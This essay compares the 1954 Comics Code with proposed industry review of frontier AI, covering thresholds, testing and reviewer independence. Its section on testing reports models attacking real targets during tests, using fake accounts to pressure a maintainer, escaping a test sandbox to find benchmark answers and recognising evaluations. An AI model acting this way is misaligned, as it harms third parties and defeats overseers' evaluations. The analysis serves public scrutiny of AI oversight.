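New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, says it will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Neither law appears to require a company to get approval before releasing a model.

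Voluntary review can't prevent laws that have already passed, but it may still help to prevent stricter ones, such as a requirement to get a licence before release. The existing laws also make voluntary review cheaper. A company that has to write a safety framework for California and hire an auditor for Illinois has already paid for some of the work the Joint Commitment requires. If that covers half of the cost of 30 in the earlier example, the extra cost is 15, and even the weaker threat, with its expected saving of 20, is enough to justify taking part. But the voluntary scheme then adds less to what the law already requires.

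The free-rider problem should be milder than it was for comics. If one of the best-known signatories left the Joint Commitment, legislators would notice. Suppose its departure raised the probability of a strict law from 0.1 to 0.45. Leaving would then cost it an expected 35 and save it 30, so it would stay even if there were no penalty for leaving. A small developer, or one based abroad, would have much less effect on Congress and could expect to benefit from the others' restraint.

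A strict federal law seems unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind, but not so unlikely that a large company could ignore the possibility. Further state laws are likelier in the near term. AI companies also can't count on the courts as much as comics publishers could, since rules about dangerous capabilities raise fewer free-speech problems than rules about stories.

### Signs that the threat is holding

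If the companies meet their December and January deadlines under the Joint Commitment, that will be welcome, but it will be weak evidence of Congress's influence because the White House is asking for the same things. It would be stronger evidence if companies made burdensome new promises when a bill was close to a vote, or if Microsoft and Amazon signed up as a bill advanced.

The senators of 1955 said they would watch the Code "with great interest" but set no date for their next report. A committee today that wanted to be taken seriously could ask for the auditors' findings by a particular month and prepare a bill that would take effect if they didn't arrive. If it holds hearings but does neither, AI companies will reasonably conclude that they can do less.

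The best test would come if the threat weakened, for instance because a strong bill failed or Congress passed a mild law that overrode the states. If the auditors then lost access or their reports became shorter, fear of legislation had probably been the companies' main reason for cooperating. If nothing changed, the companies would have some other reason to continue, as the comics publishers evidently did after 1959.

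## Whether the rules can be tied to demonstrated harm

An industry may accept reviewers to avoid a law, but someone still has to decide what the reviewers should look for. They can look for demonstrated dangers or for whatever the critics dislike. The best-known evidence that comics were dangerous came from Fredric Wertham, and for more than fifty years hardly anyone could check it.

### What Wertham's files contained

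The Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers to most researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, went to look for the many letters from librarians that his book had mentioned, and found perhaps a dozen. She also recognised children from the book in his case notes, so she photocopied the notes and compared them with the published text. She reported the results in *Seducing the Innocent* (2012).

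Wertham had argued that crime comics harmed children's moral, social, physical and mental development. Tilley (2019), in *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham´s lies*, traces his evidence mainly to young patients at a public hospital in Brooklyn, his clinic in Harlem, and a Quaker centre for people arrested over homosexual acts. *Seduction of the Innocent* had no citations or bibliography, so its readers couldn't trace a case. The National Education Association still chose it as book of the year, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*

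Tilley found changes like these:

| Child | Wertham's book | The case notes |
|---|---|---|
| Carlisle, 15 | Five boys describe what they learned from comics | Carlisle made all the remarks, and also said of learning about robbery, "Movies help a lot" |
| Dorothy, 13 | She played truant because she admired comic book characters | She was also a runaway and gang member with a reading disability, and Wertham never met her |
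| Richard, 12 | "Gerald", 11, fired an air gun at a policeman | Another boy fired it, and Richard's favourite comics were about Captain Marvel |
| Vivian, 13 | A 12-year-old expert on love comics described a theft from one of them | The theft came from *Crime Does Not Pay*, and she did not call herself a heavy reader |

In another case, Wertham linked Batman to a boy on probation for a sexual offence. He left out that the boy preferred Superman and war comics, and that the other boy in the case had previously assaulted him.

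Tilley told Boing Boing (2013) that some of the evidence was unaltered. Carlisle did say that a comic had taught him ways to commit burglaries and hold-ups, which gives slim support to the Code's rule against explaining unusual criminal methods. But one boy is much weaker evidence than five, and Carlisle had learned from films as well. The change to Vivian's case, which may have been carelessness, shifted blame to romance comics for something she had read in a crime comic.

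Accurate cases would not have proved much either. Surveys from the period found that more than 90 per cent of children and more than 80 per cent of teenagers read comics. Even if comics had no effect, a group of 100 delinquent teenagers would include about 80 readers. To find an effect, a researcher would have had to compare heavy readers with similar children who read few comics, or compare arrests before and after a local ban. Los Angeles County, which cleared the offending comics from its shops within ten days in 1948, would have been a good place to make the second comparison.

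Nyberg thinks it unfair to dismiss Wertham as a failed social scientist. He practised social psychiatry, which looks for the causes of behaviour in a patient's whole surroundings, including popular culture. On her account, popular magazines left out this reasoning and printed anecdotes, which Wertham knew would appeal more to their readers. This is a fair defence of his method, but it doesn't answer Tilley's complaint that he misreported what the children had told him. His method also makes it harder to excuse his leaving out Dorothy's gang, which was part of her surroundings.

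Tilley's work shows that the most influential case against comics was unreliable and that no one could have discovered this from reading the book, but it doesn't show that comics were harmless.

### How rules about crime reached slang

Fifteen of the Code's 32 rules on stories and art dealt with neither crime nor horror. Nyberg writes that the Code covered "problem areas" identified by Goldwater, and that it removed whatever fell short of the critics' standards. Teachers got a rule on slang and grammar, churches got rules on clothing and divorce, and people worried about delinquency got a requirement to show respect for the police. This made sense for a trade association that wanted the complaints to stop. A rule against slang was a small burden on publishers and pleased teachers, whether or not slang had ever hurt anyone.

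The decision to judge every comic by its fitness for the youngest reader made it hard to resist rules that weren't based on evidence of harm. A reviewer who had to show that a story about a corrupt mayor might lead a 16-year-old into crime would usually fail, and the story would stay. If he only had to decide whether it suited a six-year-old, he could cut it without evidence, because most stories for adults are unsuitable for six-year-olds in some way. He didn't have to consider the adults who might have enjoyed it.

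The Code went further than the age limit on sales that Wertham had proposed, although his evidence was too poor to justify even that limit.

### What a release test measures

AI testers usually choose a task that would be dangerous in the wrong hands and measure how much of it a model can do. For example, NIST, the US standards institute, published results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers told it to attack a simulated corporate network, a task with 32 steps. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it reached step 17 on average, while the US models most capable of hacking reached 28.5.

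Biology is harder to test directly, since no responsible tester would have a model help make a real pathogen. Testers use substitutes, such as asking the model difficult laboratory questions or measuring whether beginners do better at harmless lab work with its help. Tests for deception give a model a chance to gain by cheating or hiding something. Testers then examine what it did and any reasoning it wrote along the way.

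To turn these results into a decision, someone has to choose a harm, pick tasks that resemble the steps towards it, run the model many times, and set the threshold score at which extra rules apply. Setting the threshold is the least scientific part, because nobody knows whether a model becomes dangerous at step 17 of that network attack, at step 28, or only when it completes the attack. Reviewers could set it at a complete attack, at the level of a skilled human, or at whatever the public can already get from other models.

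The NSA's director currently sets the threshold for the June executive order, and companies set their own, which they sometimes change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for models that can automate AI research and for models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons. Revising a threshold is reasonable when testers learn something, but a company would also do it if a model it wanted to release had crossed the old one. Outsiders can more easily tell which reason applies if the company announces a new threshold before it tests the next model.

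### Incidents during testing

The evidence that frontier models can cause harm is much better for hacking than for anything else. Much of it comes from accidents during tests.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and had switched off the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

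The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's tally of 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to find out why this had happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results.

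Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four other cases, in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during tests that were all built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one case. A later search of 481 million found all four and nothing else as serious. In one case Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic called the behaviour in all four cases reckless, and said that Claude tended to disregard signs that its internet access was real.

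This is far better evidence than Wertham's. The testers kept transcripts, counted the runs that went wrong and the runs that didn't, and repeated the experiment. Anthropic and AISI analysed the July incident separately. Anthropic also published evidence against its own product, whereas Wertham was supporting his own campaign.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports AISI's warning that the test conditions do not reflect how customers use the model. The programmer Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards. He has a point, but criminals would also have internet access and would try to get around the safeguards. The incidents are good evidence that models can attack real targets without anyone asking them to, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen after an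 ordinary release.

For biology, the case for testing rests mostly on forecasts. Hassabis writes that frontier models already pose challenges for cybersecurity, but that nuclear and biological risks "may soon emerge". A rule that reviewers may test only for harm that has already happened would exclude biology, which would be foolish, because the first demonstration could be an epidemic. A better rule would require reviewers to identify a specific way a model could cause harm and a test that could show the model can't do it. Unlike the Code's rule on slang, a pathogen test can meet that standard.

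### Where the tests are weak

A test may not be able to detect a danger even when the danger is known to be real. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI officials of the NSA and NIST, warns that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Tests become less useful over time, results often come without a margin of error, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model.

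Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 65 per cent chance that it won't do so in any of 43 test runs. AISI caught Mythos 5's misbehaviour partly because it occurred in about a fifth of the runs.

Tests become less useful for comparing models as scores approach full marks. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, and an experimental version of its successor solved 90.5 per cent. The next model can't score much higher, however much better it is at hacking, so Moonshot will need harder tasks. Cheating also distorts scores. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. AISI describes a case in which a setup error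 had made a hacking task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in trials of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), covers several properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model and finds that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

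A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to find out whether suspicion changes behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a fair complaint, because readers can't correct for the effect if they know only that 43 per cent of the results are suspect.

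The uncertainty already affects how people interpret the July incident. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or had noticed the test.

These weaknesses affect some tests more than others. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it is able to do so, whether it treated the task as real or as a test, but if it fails, it may have been unable or may have held back. A high score on a dangerous task is therefore fairly solid evidence. The results that would clear a model for release are weaker evidence, with good behaviour in a deception test weaker still than a low score on a dangerous task.

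### Signs of a wider scope

Hassabis's proposal already goes beyond cyber and biological threats to include readable reasoning and watermarks on AI-generated images. Readable reasoning is clearly connected to danger because it is one of the things monitors rely on. Watermarks may be a good idea, and they help people recognise fake pictures, but they do nothing about a model that can break into a bank's systems.

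Government testers also study a wide range of topics. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists human influence among the areas AISI studies, and in June 2026 AISI released a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. NIST's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included scores for hacking and mathematics and a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model follows the Chinese Communist Party line. Of these tests, the CCP alignment score is the most similar to the Comics Code because it grades opinions.

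There is also a reasonable argument for rules that go beyond demonstrated harm. The Council on Foreign Relations article says that the public would not trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Goldwater could have made a similar argument for addressing the concerns of teachers and churches. A reviewer that needs public support has a reason to take up each group's complaint, so its list of rules can grow without anyone intending it to.

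So far, the widening has mostly affected what people measure or recommend. The NSA's test covers only hacking, and no developer needs a good score on Chinese politics to release a model in the United States. The 1954 comics code, by contrast, made its rules on slang and divorce conditions for getting the seal. A similar change to watch for in AI review is a measurement without a clear link to danger becoming a condition of release.

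AI reviewers also have an option Charles Murphy lacked, because a developer can offer different versions to different people. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 by invitation, mainly for defensive security work, and sells a sibling model, Fable 5, with extra safeguards to everyone else. This resembles the second seal the CMAA never created. An open-weight developer can't do the same, since anyone can download its model and try to strip out the safeguards. A cautious reviewer would have to judge such a model by its most dangerous likely user, much as Murphy judged every comic by its youngest reader.

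### The cost of one narrow restriction

Moonshot has published a rare measurement of a restriction's effects. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the ability came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

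It then gave two versions of the model the same test. For each task, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. The released version failed twice as often but was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. The cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

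The cuts appear to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a test of long coding projects, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 61.2 per cent, up from 55.95 for Kimi K3. These results count against the simple claim that restrictions make a model dull or useless. But they don't show exactly how much the cuts affected coding performance, because Moonshot doesn't seem to have published coding scores for the version without them.

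The benefit may also be small. Moonshot aimed to keep its open model from extending what AI hackers can do, and it says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This threshold is relative and will rise as closed models improve. A model that solves 81 per cent of such tasks could do a lot of damage even if a better one exists.

### What would settle the matter

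Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. A reviewer could require it for every restriction, with scores for both the dangerous ability and ordinary work. A rule that greatly lowered the score for the dangerous ability but barely lowered the one for ordinary work would be easy to defend. If a rule lowered neither score, its supporters would have to admit that they wanted it for some other reason.

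It would also help to know whether test scores predict harm. Kimi K3.1 Pro has been publicly downloadable since early November 2026, so investigators can look for it in real attacks over the coming year. If they find it often, reviewers should probably set their threshold for hacking below the 81 per cent it scored on Moonshot's test. If they rarely find it, models may become dangerous only at higher scores, or attackers may prefer other models. Investigators can't always tell which model an attacker used, so the evidence will be rough, but better than what the Code's reviewers had.

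Cheema asks for a measure of how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes nobody is testing it. That would be the most useful result on deception. Until developers can measure this, passing a deception test shouldn't count for much in a decision to release a model.

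## Who controls the reviewer

Whoever sets a threshold, or decides how much violence is excessive, can favour one company over another. The companies under review know this, and they often supply the reviewer's money and expertise. A reviewer is captured when some of the companies it reviews control it to their own advantage. It may then go easy on those companies, treat their competitors harshly, or both. Nobody is likely to admit to this, so outsiders have to look for signs.

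| Question | What would suggest capture |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | A few companies supply the money and can stop at will |
| Who appoints? | The same companies hire and dismiss the chief reviewer |
| Who writes the rules? | The rules cost their authors little and competitors a lot |
| Whose products fail? | Mostly competitors' products, while similar ones from the authors pass |
| Who can see the decisions? | Nobody outside can compare how the reviewer treats different companies |

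Industry funding alone is weak evidence that the industry controls a reviewer, since self-regulatory organisations normally depend on it. A record of each company's passes and failures would be much better evidence.

### The publishers and their administrator

Nyberg describes the comics reviewers as censors "funded by the comic book industry". Their first budget was $100,000, or about $3,600 for each of the 28 members in December 1954 if split equally. A large publisher could easily afford that, but a firm with two or three titles might have struggled.

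The publishers also hired the administrator and adopted the rules he applied. The president of their association, John Goldwater, could be outvoted only by other publishers. He published Archie, whose stories about teenagers would be little affected by a ban on werewolves. Archie later opposed loosening the Code and used the seal longer than anyone else. Goldwater may have sincerely believed that comics should be mild, but he also had an interest in rules that restricted his competitors more than him.

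Charles Murphy was more independent than this suggests. He had made the publishers cancel their horror titles before he took the job, and none of them could appeal his decisions to Goldwater or the other members.

But the publishers still controlled his budget and his job, and they paid him about a third of the salary they had first thought necessary to keep a czar honest. He also argued the industry's case to New York's legislators, which he should have left to Goldwater. The figures he released that December covered all publishers together, so nobody could tell whether he required fewer corrections from Archie than from a small competitor.

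### Was the Code written to destroy EC?

Comics fans have long suspected, with some basis, that William Gaines's competitors wrote the Code to get rid of EC. Gaines called the publishers together in 1954, and they promptly voted for title bans that would have forced him to rename *The Vault of Horror* and *Crime SuspenStories*. The Code then banned vampires, ghouls and the walking dead, all staples of EC's horror comics. Gaines resigned from the CMAA on 25 October 1955, almost a year after the Code's adoption.

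The title bans only partly explain the end of EC's horror and crime comics. EC's other two horror comics, *Tales from the Crypt* and *The Haunt of Fear*, could have kept their names. The final Code allowed "crime" in modest lettering, so *Crime SuspenStories* could have survived with a new logo. Gaines announced the end of his horror and crime comics six weeks before the Code existed, because distributors were already refusing them.

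Other publishers suffered too. EC had not joined the CMAA when Murphy demanded the cancellations, so most of the 35 horror titles presumably belonged to members. Ace and Lev Gleason closed their comic book lines in the same year as EC. Nyberg says that several companies failed partly because of the Code, "although with less fanfare", and that poor distribution and television also hurt them. These losses make it less likely that the publishers were plotting against EC.

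Fear is a better explanation. In Nyberg's account, Gaines wanted the industry to defend itself, while the other publishers wanted a quick solution to a problem that threatened their businesses. They banned what senators and newspapers had complained about most, probably knowing that the bans would hurt EC and not minding much. The later quarrel over EC's story about a black astronaut is better evidence of hostility, but that quarrel was with Murphy, who didn't publish comics himself.

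But rules can favour the people who write them even if nobody intends it. The publishers could have reduced this risk by giving the vote on horror to people who didn't sell comics, or by publishing a record of how often each company's comics were rejected. Without such a record, Gaines's suspicions were hard to prove or dismiss.

### How DC got a new Code

Decades later, one publisher got the rules changed to suit itself. By 1982 independent publishers were selling comics without the seal through the direct market, and the CMAA was running out of printed copies of the 1971 Code. It hired a consultant to write a new code, then rejected the draft.

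Most members wanted little change. Archie and Gladstone, which published Disney comics, preferred to keep the 1971 Code, and Marvel was willing to continue under it. Harvey wanted a new code but warned against "meaningless liberalization". DC argued that the old Code was an embarrassment and hindered its writers and artists. It said it was considering removing the seal from its comics. The CMAA then drafted a new Code with the broad guidelines DC wanted.

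DC got its way because it could leave the CMAA without much harm to itself. So few publishers remained active that the CMAA would have lost a large share of the comics it reviewed, and presumably of its income, if DC had left. DC was pursuing its own interests, but the result wasn't obviously bad for anyone else. Older readers probably gained from looser rules, and the other publishers could keep their comics as mild as they liked.

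Keeping the specific rules secret is harder to defend. The Comics Magazine Association of America's *Comics Code 1989* (1989) promises comics that a parent can buy "with confidence". It accepts violence where "dramatically appropriate", tells publishers to avoid "excessive" bloodshed, and approves costumes within "contemporary styles and fashions", a standard that is hard to apply to superheroes. The specific rules were in a second document, "Editorial Guidelines", which the association forbade anyone to release to the public.

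Parents could read every rule of the 1954 Code, but by 1990 they could read only general principles and had to trust the publishers about the rest. The publishers had the unpublished guidelines, so the secrecy kept them only from the public. A secret hacking test for AI models at least keeps its questions from the companies under review.

### Three founders and a movable boundary

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start with fewer companies in charge than the CMAA did. Seventeen publishers announced the CMAA, while three companies are planning the Authority. Unless the three founders add other members or outside directors, they will choose the chief executive of a body that sets standards for their own models and, they presumably hope, for Meta's and xAI's.

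Hassabis's proposal raises a different worry, because its benchmarks would decide which developers counted as Frontier Labs. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that membership would determine who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules. Established companies would therefore want to set the threshold to their own advantage, either low, so that a small competitor had to pay for expensive tests, or high, so that the competitor had no vote.

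Thomas would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model, and would let a government supervisor change it. This measure is crude, as Thomas concedes, because it reflects the scale of training rather than what a model can do, but a company can't lower its count by choosing a favourable test. The supervisor would also set the rules for open-weight models, so that developers of closed models couldn't write rules for competitors who give theirs away.

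Hassabis would give board seats to open-source developers and independent experts. This would at least let them see and question what the leading companies were doing, but they would need enough seats to stop any of it.

### How FINRA balances its board

The board of FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas explains that a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. If everyone votes, the public governors win whenever they all agree. If the industry governors vote together, they can tie with one public governor's support and win with two.

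Because that margin is narrow, critics worry about what the Council on Foreign Relations article calls "composition drift". The public governors' interests may change over time, and the board may then give less consideration to the public even though the number of seats on each side stays the same.

Federal supervision provides a second check on FINRA. Thomas notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can also add to them or delete parts of them. A firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal to the Commission and then to a federal court.

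The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues for an AI version of FINRA and notes that member firms, not taxpayers, fund FINRA. Members also funded the CMAA, but a comics publisher could leave and stay in business if it found another way to sell its comics. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public can't leave FINRA, so they can't threaten to leave as DC did.

Thomas writes that any government supervisor will follow the party in power, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The AI body would therefore need a board that could resist both the industry and the White House. Thomas suggests terms of more than four years, removal only by the board itself, and two or three more independent governors than industry ones. If the Standards Authority's three founders each took a seat, the board would need at least five independent governors.

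Independent governors would be hard to find. Thomas would require each new independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. This should select people both groups respect, but it would also let the companies veto their best-informed critics. FINRA's definition of independence might exclude many other candidates, because many people who can judge a frontier model have worked for an AI company or hope to.

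### Paying for a favourable opinion

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to borrowers who pay for their own credit ratings. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to judge how likely it is to repay investors. If that agency is strict, the company can go to another, so each agency has a reason to be generous. Agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and the public lost trust in them.

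Comics publishers couldn't shop around like this because there was one Code office and one seal, but AI companies can. Each signatory of the Joint Commitment is to hire its own outside auditor, and no announced rule stops it from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one a year later. The Standards Authority could help by certifying auditors and decertifying lenient ones. But the Authority's founders would also be the auditors' customers, so they might not want it to be very strict.

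The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on" tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, caught Claude Mythos 5 attacking real people during its tests. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. If it also assigned them to companies, an evaluator that failed a company's model would no longer depend on that company for its next job.

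### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some evaluators now work inside the companies they assess. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, employee-like access. Six people received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

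Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

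METR had already started an assessment that showed how such terms work in practice. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

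Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, and people who fear an AI race might approve of it, but a company hiding something embarrassing would give the same reason. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

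Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from a few exceptions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. The later study examined one company's research more closely and probably involved more trade secrets. If so, closer access may make reports better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

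A company can also influence an assessment by limiting what the evaluator studies. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. This may be more serious than redacting a finding, because the evaluator never produces one. The public knows about the dropped check because METR disclosed it.

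In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to remove. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

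METR's published findings suggest that these ties haven't made it timid. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

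Gyges is more persuasive about power. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove a government supervisor. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Another weakness of such arrangements is that a reviewer may need the company's permission to check its fixes. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the system the company used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. Murphy's staff could buy a printed comic and compare it with their microfilm, but METR would need OpenAI to let it look again.

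### Dividing the reviewer's work

The Council on Foreign Relations authors would divide the work among separate bodies, each with its own source of money:

- **Standards.** Only money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Testing tools.** AI companies would fund shared equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering body.
- **Evaluations.** Public-interest institutions would run the tests. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology expertise in civil rights.

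Companies would also sign multiyear agreements that tied their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so a company angry about a bad result couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The Cato Institute has a related concern about proposals for an AI version of FINRA, which often give one institution the job of writing standards, inspecting companies and judging disputes.

This plan would have dealt with several of the CMAA's problems. Goldwater could not have written rules for his competitors, and Murphy would not have been paid by the publishers whose comics he read. It would have done less about DC's threat to leave, because a seal loses much of its value when a major publisher drops it, whoever pays for the review.

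Finding a neutral source of funding would be hard. Thomas considers funding from Congress too unstable and prefers a charge on companies that supply computing power. Google is one of those companies, so a developer under review would still provide some of the money. A compulsory charge would prevent Google from stopping its payments, but it would require a law.

A reviewer can get money from outside the industry more easily than expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and argues that insiders can write rules faster and more expertly than a government agency. Standards writers who are independent of the companies might produce poor tests. The division between writing standards and building tools could also break down, because whoever builds a simulated network for hacking tests has already decided much of what counts as hacking.

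The Council on Foreign Relations proposal acknowledges that no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. It also says that the industry can't be a neutral convener for itself, and recommends that a small coalition of research, civil-society and technical organisations work with the companies and the government to design the Standards Authority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have started designing it themselves.

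## What makes companies comply

Companies can ignore even a fair, expert and well-paid reviewer. The Comics Code Authority could only withhold its seal; it could not fine publishers or stop them from printing. The seal mattered because wholesalers, which Nyberg calls the Authority's "enforcement arm", refused most comics without it.

### Why the wholesalers cooperated

The senators who held the 1954 hearings doubted that wholesalers could act as censors. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that using some 1,350 wholesale firms this way would be "highly impractical and wasteful". Samuel Black, a wholesaler from Springfield, Massachusetts, testified that a wholesaler carried thousands of titles, had no time to read them before shipping them to shops, and might not be a good judge of morals or law (*Testimony of Samuel Black*, 1954). But wholesalers could easily refuse a title, because comics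 arrived in cartons labelled with the title and they could send a carton back unopened.

Once Charles Murphy's staff were reviewing comics under the Code, a wholesaler only had to know which ones had passed. Black's association, which had about 270 members in 21 states and the District of Columbia, had asked for a similar arrangement. It wanted publishers and national distributors to be responsible for screening comics, since they were better placed to know what was in them.

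Wholesalers also lived among the people who were complaining. A publisher in New York could ignore an angry parents' group in Springfield more easily than Black could. He described his members as "jealous of their positions in the communities", and his association had been urging them since 1951 to reject borderline material. He also cited the recent conviction of a Canadian wholesaler over the contents of three crime magazines. Mitchell reports that a Gallup poll in November 1954 found that 70 per cent of Americans thought comics were partly to blame for teenage crime.

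Wholesalers probably lost little money by refusing a comic. Helen Meyer, Dell's vice-president, told the senators that most crime and horror comics sold fewer than 250,000 copies an issue, and that their publishers "put them out and they have to take them back in again". She was criticizing her competitors, but the market was certainly crowded. Coville writes that by 1955 distributors, wholesalers and large retailers were choosing the most popular titles anyway. A wholesaler who dropped an unsealed comic could replace it with a sealed one at the same price.

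The same refusal could ruin a publisher. The Senate committee heard that an average publisher broke even when it sold about 65 per cent of the copies it printed. Suppose a publisher printed 300,000 copies and sold 225,000, or 75 per cent. If wholesalers who accounted for 14 per cent of those sales refused the comic, sales would fall to 193,500, just below the 195,000 needed to break even. Printing fewer copies wouldn't have helped much, because publishers considered about 300,000 the minimum for reaching enough newsstands. The Code could therefore work even if many wholesalers ignored it.

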